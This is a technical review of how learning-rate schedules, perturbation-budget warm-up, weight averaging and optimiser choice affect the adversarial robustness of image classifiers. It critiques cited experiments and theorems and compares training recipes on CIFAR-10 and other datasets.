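Liu and colleagues, who described gradient scattering, brought restarts and snapshot ensembles into adversarial training. Their periodic adversarial scheduling resets both the learning rate and the perturbation budget. In its linear form, the budget at epoch d of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\left(\varepsilon_{target},\;\varepsilon_{max}\,\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

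A cosine form follows a smoother curve. On CIFAR-10, the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255. The warm-up appears to be scaled to the length of each period. If so, the budget reaches its target halfway through each period.

They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. Without resets, the learning rate followed the usual piecewise decay. With resets at epochs 100 and 150, the run had three periods of 100, 50 and 50 epochs, each with a compressed copy of the whole schedule. They saved a network at the end of each period and averaged the three networks' predictions. AutoPGD in the table is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, here with the DLR loss.

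| Resets and ensemble | Budget | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Constant | 81.4% | 45.0% | 43.4% | 49.4% |
| No | Cosine warm-up | 81.6% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 50.4% |
| No | Linear warm-up | 81.5% | 46.5% | 44.6% | 50.3% |
| Yes | Constant | 79.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| Yes | Cosine warm-up | 80.1% | 51.4% | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| Yes | Linear warm-up | 79.7% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 53.5% |

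With a constant budget, the resets and ensemble together raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points under PGD and 5.6 under AutoPGD, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4. Standard deviations across runs were below 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Warming up the budget added at most 1.5 points under PGD without resets and 0.4 with them.

The gains were smaller for a VGG network, an older design without residual connections. Resets and the ensemble raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 43.8% to 45.8%, and linear warm-up brought it to 47.0%. Without resets, linear warm-up barely changed VGG's robustness but raised its clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a periodic learning rate, but cosine warm-up of the budget raised robust accuracy under PGD from 91.4% to 93.4%.

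Warming up the learning rate instead, which doesn't weaken the attacks, did not match this result on the digits. Increasing the attack budget gradually also made it possible to train very narrow networks that failed to converge with a constant budget of 0.4. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that strong attacks keep the weights from leaving their starting region.

### Where the six points could come from

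The CIFAR-10 comparison is between an ensemble of three networks and the single final network of another run, so we can't credit the six-point gain to the schedule alone. The two schedules are otherwise well matched, since each has learning rates that sum to 10.55 over all epochs and spends 100 epochs at a rate of 0.01 or below.

The run without resets has those 100 low-rate epochs in one block, while the periodic run splits them into blocks of 50, 25 and 25, with the rate returning to 0.1 between blocks. Because robust overfitting builds up at low rates, the three saved networks may have overfitted less than the single one. Part of the gain could come from these shorter low-rate stages, even if the restarts and the ensemble had no other effect.

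An early-stopped baseline would have tested this. Without resets, robust accuracy was 45.0%, close to the 44.9% that Hong Liu measured for the final checkpoint of a 200-epoch piecewise run. The best checkpoint in that run reached 52.1%, and Rice and colleagues reached 53.3%. Both of these single networks beat the three-network ensemble, which reached 51.0%, also under ten-step PGD.

This comparison across papers is rough. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 appears to be half as wide as the standard one, and their weight decay of 0.001 was twice the usual value. The weight decay could matter because Pang and colleagues found robustness to be sensitive to it. Still, early stopping could plausibly account for the whole gain.

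Two more controls would separate the remaining effects. Testing the last network of the periodic run alone would show whether restarts make a single network more robust. Averaging the predictions of three good checkpoints from a run without restarts would show how much the averaging contributes. A conference reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper asked how the method performed without the ensemble, but the published version does not include that result.

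An ensemble also isn't guaranteed to be more robust than a well-trained single network. In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe a dilemma in training ensembles. Perturbations aimed at each member are not the worst for the ensemble, but perturbations aimed at the ensemble are too weak for its members and make them more alike. They list 52% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for an earlier ensemble of four wide ResNets, compared with 56.2% for their own early-stopped single network with the same architecture.

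Liu and colleagues also tested whether adversarially trained networks lie in connected regions of the loss landscape. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and fitted a curve between each pair that minimized the average loss along it. After ordinary training, or adversarial training with a small attack budget, the loss stayed low along the whole curve. With larger budgets, every curve they found passed through networks with higher loss than the pair it connected.

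Averaging the weights of distant solutions is therefore riskier in adversarial training, which gives some reason to average predictions instead after a restart. But networks trained from different starting weights are probably further apart than successive networks from a single run. Fitting curves between the three snapshots of a periodic run would be a more direct test.

### Weight averaging in adversarial training

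*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that, early in training, the running average of the weights reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Averaging also made the result less sensitive to early stopping, which can miss the most robust checkpoint. Both findings fit the calculation above, in which the average is good even while the current weights are noisy.

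Weight averaging doesn't prevent robust overfitting by itself. In Wang, Li and colleagues' tests, networks with averaged weights still lost about six points of robust accuracy after the standard tenfold cut in the learning rate, but almost none after a much smaller cut. Averaging may therefore help mainly by making a large cut unnecessary.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network also learns from the softened predictions of networks trained earlier. Across five datasets and several kinds of adversarial training, they report gains of 3.7 to 6.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy. They also report a better trade-off than early stopping gives. Clean accuracy may gain more because it usually keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked,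 so limiting robust overfitting allows longer training. These gains come from both techniques together, and averaging alone may contribute less.

Hwang and colleagues came closest to comparing cycling with averaging. They averaged the weights over the last four epochs, put the average back into the network after every epoch, and used a learning rate four times their baseline's. This appears to have raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.0% to 56.1% at the best checkpoint, under ten-step PGD. Training more often on images that the network misclassified raised it further, to 58.6%. They write that, with weight averaging, cyclical learning rates did worse than a constant rate, but they give no figures and don't make clear who ran the experiment. They didn't use AutoAttack, although 1,000-step PGD lowered the 58.6% by only 0.4 points.

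*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that plain weight averaging in one-step training still ends in catastrophic overfitting, because nearly all the weights added late in training come from collapsed networks. Its remedy adjusts how fast the average changes according to the quality of the training attacks, so that collapsed networks count for less. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that data augmentation raised robust accuracy significantly when they combined it with weight averaging, contrary to earlier findings.

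### Raising the attack strength during fine-tuning

Budget warm-up has a much larger effect when adversarial training starts from a network pretrained on ordinary images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned six such networks on five datasets for 50 epochs. They compared a fixed budget with this schedule:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{target}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_{target} & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

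With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on unaltered images for the first quarter of the run and on images attacked at full strength only in the last quarter. The table averages their results over all 30 combinations of network and dataset, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step AutoPGD at the target budget.

| Target budget | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
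| 4/255 | Fixed | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| 4/255 | Scheduled | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | Fixed | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| 8/255 | Scheduled | 69.3% | 21.7% |

Much of the average gain comes from cases where fixed-budget training failed almost completely. For example, a Swin transformer fine-tuned to recognise aircraft models at a budget of 4/255 reached 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule. Where fixed-budget training worked reasonably well, the schedule often raised clean accuracy at some loss of robustness. Robust accuracy fell in nine of the 30 combinations at 4/255, including four of the six networks on dog breeds.

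The trade-off was clearer for networks with adversarial pretraining, which needed the schedule less. On aircraft at 4/255, one such network gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy but lost 12.3 points of robust accuracy.

Ngnawé and colleagues trace the failures to a delay in learning the new task. In training without attacks, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With a fixed attack budget of 4/255, the Swin transformer began to learn around epoch 10 on a dataset of everyday objects, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Final accuracy tended to be lower when the delay was longer.

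The learning-rate schedule could make this delay more harmful. All the runs used cosine decay after a short warm-up. If we ignore the warm-up, the rate at epoch 30 is about a third of its peak, and only a tenth of the run's summed learning rates remains. A network that starts learning at that point can adapt little before the run ends. Holding the rate high until learning begins, or restarting it afterwards, might rescue some of the fixed-budget runs, but the experiments tested neither change.

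Limited tuning might also explain some failures. Ngnawé and colleagues spent only 30 minutes on each search for a peak learning rate and weight decay. If every setting they tried gave accuracy near chance, the choice between them was close to arbitrary. They chose these values for the fixed-budget runs and reused them with the schedule, so the schedule had no tuning advantage.

The attack strength has to rise gradually. The next table varies T₁ and T₂ for the Swin transformer on cars, with a target of 4/255.

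| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden switch) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

Switching from no attack to the full attack at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered. Reaching the full budget by epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy and 3.6 points less clean accuracy than the standard schedule, so the standard settings are not the best choice if robustness matters most.

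## Models trained without adversarial examples

Nearly all the networks described so far were trained on attacked images at some stage. Without such training, a network has almost no robustness to a white-box attack (one with access to the weights) at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Researchers who study the learning rate in ordinary training therefore use weaker attacks, with some denying the attacker access to the weights and others shrinking the budget. The choice of attack matters because a low learning rate can help against one kind and hurt against another.

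### One network at different learning rates

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, using SGD with cosine decay for up to 200 epochs. They varied the initial learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.4 and tested each network on 1,000 images with two attacks, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255. One was a transfer attack, which searched for perturbations that fool ten substitute networks of various designs at once. The other was Square Attack, a query attack, limited to 500 queries per image.

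| Initial rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but halved it under the query attack and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Nearly all the gain under the transfer attack came at rates below 0.004, far lower than people normally use with SGD on this network. Between 0.01 and 0.4, robust accuracy was 1% or less under the transfer attack and between 22% and 29% under the query attack.

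Zimmer and Karame report their largest effects, 64 points for transfer attacks and 28 for query attacks, for an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a third of the data. On ImageNet, with a step schedule, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised transfer robustness by 9 points, from 11% to 20%, but reduced query robustness and clean accuracy by 22 points each, from 34% to 12% and from 69% to 47%.

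Their robustness score might favour the low rates. The formula counts an image as robust if the attack leaves its predicted class unchanged, whether or not that class was correct. The network trained at 0.0001 misclassified 17% of images before the attack. If they applied the formula literally, some of those images could count as robust.

### From the learning rate to smoothness in the input

Zimmer and Karame's explanation starts from the 2/η relation, by which a lower learning rate allows training to reach sharper regions of the loss landscape. They then argue that a network whose loss is sharp with respect to its weights also has a less smooth loss with respect to its input. The loss is smoother when the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the input image is smaller, which means its slope changes more gradually as the image changes.

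It's easiest to see why the two should be related in a network whose first layer multiplies the whole image x by a weight matrix W. Any change δ to the image then has the same effect as a particular change to the weights:

$$\left(W+\frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x = W(x+\delta)$$

If the loss on this image bends gently when W changes, it must also bend gently when x changes. Writing s_θ and s_x for the largest curvature of the loss in the weights and in the input, we get

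$$s_x \le \frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,s_\theta$$

This is only a guide for a ResNet, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, and no single change to the filter can reproduce an arbitrary change to the image. The inequality also concerns the loss on one image, while the learning rate limits the sharpness of the average loss. But input smoothness has an advantage over sharpness as a measure, because Dinh and colleagues' rescaling of the layers changes s_θ without changing the network's outputs, so it can't change s_x.

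In an extended version of the paper, Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on 100 CIFAR-10 images. It rose as the learning rate fell, as their explanation predicts.

But the stability limit probably can't explain the whole trend. With the momentum they used, the limit is about 3.8/η. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of a CIFAR-10 network peaked at about 2,228 even with infinitely small steps. If the ResNet-18 behaves similarly, the limit no longer constrains sharpness at learning rates below about 0.0017. Yet transfer robustness kept rising at lower rates, from 15% at 0.002 to 49% at 0.0002.

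### Why smoothness could help against one attack and hurt against the other

For query attacks, Zimmer and Karame rely on an earlier bound by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the smallest perturbation δ that raises the loss by an amount c, enough to change the prediction:

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2s_x c^2}{\|g\|^3}\;\le\;\|\delta\|\;\le\;\frac{c}{g^\top u}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and u is the direction in which the loss curves most. If c is 1 and g has length 2, the lower bound is 0.5 − s_x/4. An attacker then needs a perturbation of at least 0.4 when s_x is 0.4, but the bound guarantees nothing once s_x reaches 2. Higher curvature therefore weakens the guarantee, but it does not prove that a smaller perturbation will work, because the upper bound doesn't contain s_x.

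The bound covers the smallest harmful perturbation, however the attacker finds it, so smoother networks should better resist white-box attacks as well as query attacks.

For transfer attacks, what matters most is whether the substitute's gradient points in the same direction as the target's. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, give a simple approximation. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

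$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, S\, \|\nabla_x L_{target}\|$$

where S is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's own gradient has S = 1. In the extended version, Zimmer and Karame measured S between a substitute trained at a rate of 0.1 and targets trained at various rates. The median was around 0.25 for targets with high rates and approached zero for those with low rates. To a first approximation, the transfer attack on a high-rate target is therefore a quarter as effective as a white-box attack, and on a low-rate target it has almost no effect.

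Zimmer and Karame also state a formal proposition, that an upper bound on the probability of a successful transfer falls as the target becomes less smooth. Their formula doesn't support this. The part of the bound that depends on the target has the form

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)-s_x\varepsilon^2}$$

where ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ is its lowest loss on any wrong label and B is the greatest length of its gradient. A larger s_x makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, the opposite of what the proposition claims. A lower S does reduce the bound. So the case for low rates against transfer attacks rests on the measured gradient similarity, not on the loss of smoothness itself.

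### Substitutes trained at other rates

All ten substitutes in the transfer attack used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The targets trained at 0.0001 were therefore much less like the substitutes than those trained at 0.1. An attacker who suspected that the defender had used a low rate could train substitutes the same way, but Zimmer and Karame did not test this. The 48% was measured only against substitutes with default settings, and it could drop considerably against others. It might also stay about the same if low rates make networks differ from one another too.

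They report no white-box test either. The limit of 500 queries makes the test mild, since the version of Square Attack in AutoAttack makes up to 5,000. More queries would probably have lowered all the query results and might have changed the differences between rates.

The paper compares its best settings with adversarial training, which was far better against both attacks at almost the same clean accuracy. A search over 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size found a single network with 87% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The adversarially trained network had 86% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 69% and 68%. Zimmer and Karame point out that adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics card per model, whereas their chosen settings needed only 41 epochs of ordinary training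 on average. That comparison excludes the computation used in the search.

### Is it the size of the rate or the shape of the schedule?

These experiments varied the size of the learning rate but not the shape of the schedule, which was cosine decay on CIFAR-10 and step decay on ImageNet. Zimmer and Karame cite the earlier paper by Andreina and colleagues on the effect of the shape, which they say shows that the scheduler has "only minimal impact on robustness".

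Andreina and colleagues studied ensembles in which each network was trained on its own share of CIFAR-10, with its own tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay. In some ensembles all networks used the same schedule, and in others each network's schedule was chosen at random from five, including cosine, step and exponential decay. Under transfer attacks, ensembles of three, five and seven networks had average robust accuracies of 60%, 71% and 74% with mixed schedules, and 60%, 70% and 74% with a shared one.

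A regression over all the CIFAR-10 experiments gave the same result. Mixing schedules changed robust accuracy by −0.9 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 0.3, p = 0.135). On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the estimate was −0.1 points.

This is good evidence that mixing schedules within an ensemble does little to improve transfer robustness, but it doesn't show that one schedule is as good as another. An ensemble whose members all use cosine decay and one whose members all use step decay both count as unmixed, so the regression doesn't compare them. Andreina and colleagues used a different shared schedule in each of five base configurations, but the configurations also differed in architecture and optimiser.

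In the same regression, the estimated gain from independent tuning on CIFAR-10 is 34.5 points. This doesn't establish that the size of the learning rate matters far more than the schedule, because the independently tuned networks each trained on only a share of the dataset, while the members of the baseline ensembles trained on all of it. Splitting the data can have a large effect by itself. At the default rate of 0.1, Zimmer and Karame measured 0% transfer robustness for a single network, 45% for five networks trained on separate fifths of the data, and 63% for seven trained on sevenths. On Fashion-MNIST, where the baseline was already about 94% robust, the gain from independent tuning was only 0.3 points.

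### Persistency of excitation

*Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2021) offers a theoretical reason to choose a particular learning rate. The idea comes from adaptive control, where engineers estimate the unknown parameters of a system while it runs. The estimates converge reliably only if the system's inputs keep varying in enough directions. For example, repeated measurements of a straight line at a single point cannot determine both its slope and its height.

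In the standard model, the estimation error z follows the equation dz/dt = −ΦΦᵀz, where the matrix Φ describes the inputs. The inputs are persistently exciting if there are positive numbers μ₁, μ₂ and T such that, at every time t,

$$\mu_1 I \;\le\; \int_t^{t+T}\Phi(s)\,\Phi(s)^\top ds \;\le\; \mu_2 I$$

The lower limit guarantees that the error shrinks in every direction by at least a fixed proportion within every period of length T, so the error goes to zero exponentially fast.

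Sridhar and colleagues treat training as an estimation problem whose answer is a set of "true" weights θ*. Their theorem concerns full-batch gradient descent and makes two assumptions. The gradient must change by at most β times the distance the weights move (they write L for this constant). Each step must also point at least partly towards θ* as seen from where the step lands:

$$(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_{k+1}) \ge 0$$

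According to the theorem, if every learning rate is below 1/β, each step follows a persistently excited path and the weights converge to their true values, θ*. The only link to robustness is a conjecture that these true weights also keep the network's output constant over the largest region around each input.

The theorem doesn't prove that a low learning rate leads to a robust network, even if its assumptions hold. A counterexample has two weights and the loss ½(w₁ − 1)², so w₂ has no effect in training. w₂ multiplies an input feature that is always zero in the training data but that an attacker can change, so the most robust solution is (1, 0). Here β is 1, and gradient descent from (0, 0.5) at a rate of 0.5 satisfies both assumptions with θ* = (1, 0). It still converges to (1, 0.5), because the gradient with respect to w₂ is always zero.

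The schedule can also prevent convergence by falling too fast. On the loss ½w², rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are all below 1/β, but the weight stops halfway to the minimum. The proof uses a new Φ for each step but does not show that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every time, which the definition requires.

The theorem is also hard to apply to real training. Sridhar and colleagues checked the assumption about step directions by using each run's final weights as θ*, but this check can't show whether those weights are the true ones or the robust ones. The assumption held throughout training only with large batches. The smoothness assumption fails for an adversarial loss because its gradient can jump when the worst perturbation changes.

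### Testing rates of 1/β and 2/β

To choose a rate in practice, Sridhar and colleagues trained each network once with a standard schedule, saved its weights and gradients after every epoch, and estimated β from how fast the gradient changed between epochs. They then retrained with the same schedule, scaled to start at 1/β. They also tried starting at 2/β, roughly the highest constant rate at which gradient descent converges. The table gives robust accuracy after ordinary training, averaged over five seeds, under 20-step PGD with a budget of only 1/255. Initial learning rates are in brackets.

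| Network and dataset | Batch size | Standard (0.1) | Start at 1/β | Start at 2/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 24.7% | 28.7% (0.28) | 31.9% (0.57) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 24.8% | 27.4% (0.093) | 35.8% (0.19) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 28.8% | 39.1% (0.084) | 34.2% (0.17) |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 12.1% | 14.8% (0.18) | 16.0% (0.37) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 256 | 6.9% | 7.6% (0.11) | 8.5% (0.23) |
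| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 256 | 9.4% | 12.5% (0.069) | 13.5% (0.14) |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 256 | 1.8% | 2.1% (0.096) | 2.0% (0.19) |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 15 points, but the largest difference between these averages is 11 points, for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases.

The theory doesn't explain the gains well. In three of the seven rows, the standard rate of 0.1 was below the estimated 1/β, so it already met the theorem's condition, yet raising the rate still improved robustness. Starting at 2/β, which breaks the condition, beat the standard schedule in every row and beat 1/β in five of the seven. The estimates of β, between 3.5 and 14.5, are also probably too low, because they come from a few hundred points along one path, and Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness in the hundreds in ordinary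 training.

A simpler explanation is that 0.1 was too low for the batch size. It is a common choice for batches of 128, but Sridhar and colleagues used batches of 1,000 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10 so that their assumption about step directions would hold. With so few updates per epoch, the ResNet-20 reached only 81.6% clean accuracy. Three of the four largest gains came from these large-batch runs.

In adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the gains were much smaller. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.1% to 52.6% for a wide ResNet with TRADES, from 42.7% to 43.0% for a ResNet-50 with PGD training, and from 59.4% to 59.7% for a wide ResNet trained with 500,000 extra images. The introduction reports gains of up to 0.7 points. Both new rates beat the published settings in all three cases, so the effect is probably real, but it's small enough that a modest search over learning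 rates could plausibly match it.

### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) studied batch size in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*. Yao and colleagues had reported that large batches lead to sharper minima and less robust networks. Kamath and colleagues suspected that the learning rate was part of the reason, because comparisons usually keep it fixed as the batch size grows.

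They trained small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18 on unaltered images for 100 epochs, at a constant learning rate and without weight decay. One set of runs used a rate of 0.01 for every batch size. Another kept the ratio of rate to batch size at 0.00015625, which gives a rate of 0.01 for a batch of 64 and 0.16 for a batch of 1,024. They tested the networks with FGSM and PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) on CIFAR-10.

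At a fixed learning rate, robust accuracy usually fell as the batch size grew. When the ratio of learning rate to batch size was fixed instead, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and sharpness all stayed roughly constant. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' result in adversarial training, where raising the rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of the lost robustness. In both experiments, the higher rate could have helped by adding noise or just by moving the weights further in total.

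The ratio of learning rate to batch size can't be the only factor in robustness to transfer attacks. When Zimmer and Karame raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at a learning rate of 0.1, transfer robustness reached 26% for networks trained on the full dataset. A batch size of 128 gives the same ratio at a learning rate of about 0.006, but they measured transfer robustness between 1% and 5% at rates of 0.004 and 0.008.

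Kamath and colleagues also found an exception that challenges explanations based on sharpness. For one small network on Fashion-MNIST, larger batches at a fixed learning rate increased sharpness, as usual, but also increased robust accuracy under both FGSM and PGD.

### SGD and adaptive methods

Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp give each weight its own learning rate, which is higher where recent gradients have been small. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared these methods with SGD on seven datasets. For each method, they tried many learning rates and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over random noise and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The figures in brackets are upper bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the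 most its output can change per unit of change in the input.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% (26.8) | 57.7% (28.7) | 56.5% (37.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% (40.4) | 45.3% (41.9) | 47.6% (41.7) |
| SVHN | 69.1% (22.7) | 65.6% (30.5) | 65.4% (28.3) |

SGD gave the most robust network and the lowest bound on all seven datasets, while clean accuracy hardly differed. The bound is only a rough guide to robustness, though. On CIFAR-100, the three bounds are within 4% of each other, but SGD's robust accuracy is 8 to 10 points higher.

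Ma and colleagues trace the difference to parts of the image that training leaves unconstrained. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images, starting with the finest detail, barely affected accuracy on normal test images. They also added noise to the test images one frequency band at a time. Noise in the coarsest band lowered accuracy about equally for all the networks, but noise in the finer bands lowered it much more for those trained with Adam and RMSProp than for the others.

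They also analysed a linear model with three frequencies, one of which never appears in the training data. Among weights that fit the data perfectly, the adversarial risk is

$$R_{adv}=\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

so any weight on the unused frequency makes the model less robust without improving its fit. Gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, changes every pixel's weight by the same amount at each step, which also changes the weight on the unused frequency. In a simulation, the adversarial risk ended about 15% higher with sign descent.

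The learning rate η hardly matters in this model. Gradient descent reaches the same solution at any stable rate, and sign descent ends within a distance of order η of a solution that doesn't depend on η. But the analysis leaves out weight decay, which would shrink the weight on the unused frequency by an amount that depends on η.

This suggests another explanation for Zimmer and Karame's results. With their momentum and weight decay, a 200-epoch run at an initial rate of 0.1 would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factof about six million. A run at 0.0001 would shrink it by only 1.6%. A network trained at the low rate would therefore keep its random initial weights in directions that training doesn't use. These weights would give an attacker more to exploit, which fits the lower robustness to query attacks. They would also differ from the substitutes' weights, which fits the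 near-zero gradient similarity.

Zimmer and Karame also found that lowering weight decay at a learning rate of 0.1 raised transfer robustness to about 27% for networks trained on the full dataset, as expected under this explanation. Query robustness for these networks changed little, which fits less well. Lowering the learning rate while raising weight decay in proportion would test the explanation directly.

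### Can the choice of attack explain the disagreements?

The main disagreement is that low learning rates help in Zimmer and Karame's transfer tests, while higher rates mostly help in Sridhar and colleagues' tests and in Kamath and colleagues' large-batch runs. The type of attack can explain this. PGD and FGSM use the target's own gradient, and Square Attack uses the target's own outputs, so unlike a transfer attack, they don't depend on how closely the target resembles another network. Higher rates mostly help against these attacks, at least up to a point. Very low rates help only against the transfer attack, which used substitutes trained at a rate of 0.1.

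Sridhar and colleagues found gains of up to 11 points for perturbations an eighth of the usual size. These gains don't imply that an ordinary network at any learning rate would have useful white-box robustness at 8/255.

Two results go against the trend, and the type of attack can't explain them because both come from white-box attacks. One is Kamath and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network, which became more robust as the batch size increased with the learning rate fixed. The other is Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which gained ten points when the initial learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.084 and half as much when it rose to 0.17. Results varied by about 2.5 points across seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the ten-point gain. Neither paper ran AutoAttack on its ordinarily trained networks, so gradient masking is possible in both cases.

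## Schedules used in the strongest published robust models

The most robust published classifiers come from adversarial training, and their papers describe the learning-rate schedules used. This evidence is observational, because each team chose a full training setup and none varied the schedule while holding the rest fixed. Leaderboard results can therefore show that a schedule is good enough to reach a certain robust accuracy, but not that a different schedule would have done worse.

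Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024, so there are no leading entries from 2025 or 2026 to examine. Research has continued outside the leaderboard. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improves when the classifier also learns to match the internal representations of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise.

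### The recipes

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020 comes from four papers. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find which settings mattered. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added images from generative models. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Zekai Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ReBAT, used a newer diffusion model and many more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the current leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they worked out how best to divide computation between a larger network and more images.

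The table compares their best CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 with the model from Rice and colleagues. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whether original or added.

| Recipe | Year | Schedule | Epochs | Added images | Weight averaging | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 2020 | Piecewise decay | 200 | None | No | 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | Piecewise decay | 200 | None | Yes | 57.2% |
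| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | Piecewise decay | 400 | 500,000 real | Yes | 65.9% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | Piecewise decay | 800 | 1 million generated | Yes | 64.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | Cyclic with cosine annealing | 2,000 | 50 million generated | Yes | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | Cyclic with cosine annealing | 10,000 | 300 million generated | Yes | 73.7% |

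By default, Gowal and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters, while Rebuffi and colleagues cut it tenfold once, at two thirds. They used these schedules in their main experiments, but their record-setting models may not have followed them exactly.

RobustBench also lists a 2024 model with a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, which Bunzel counts as the most robust. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an operation called MeanSparse added after training, so it was trained with the same schedule. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, so it puts the original first.

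### What changed along with the schedule

The best recipes have moved from sudden cuts in the learning rate to a smooth fall, though the exact shape of the schedule is less clear. Wang and colleagues cite Smith and Topin for their schedule, which suggests a one-cycle schedule with a curved rise and fall. But they also call 0.2 the "initial" rate, which suggests something closer to plain cosine decay. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their schedule in the same words.

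Much of the improvement came before this change. Rebuffi and colleagues raised Gowal and colleagues' 57.1% to 60.1% without added images by combining weight averaging with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Generated images gave 63.6%, and using both gave 64.2%. All of these results appear to have used piecewise decay.

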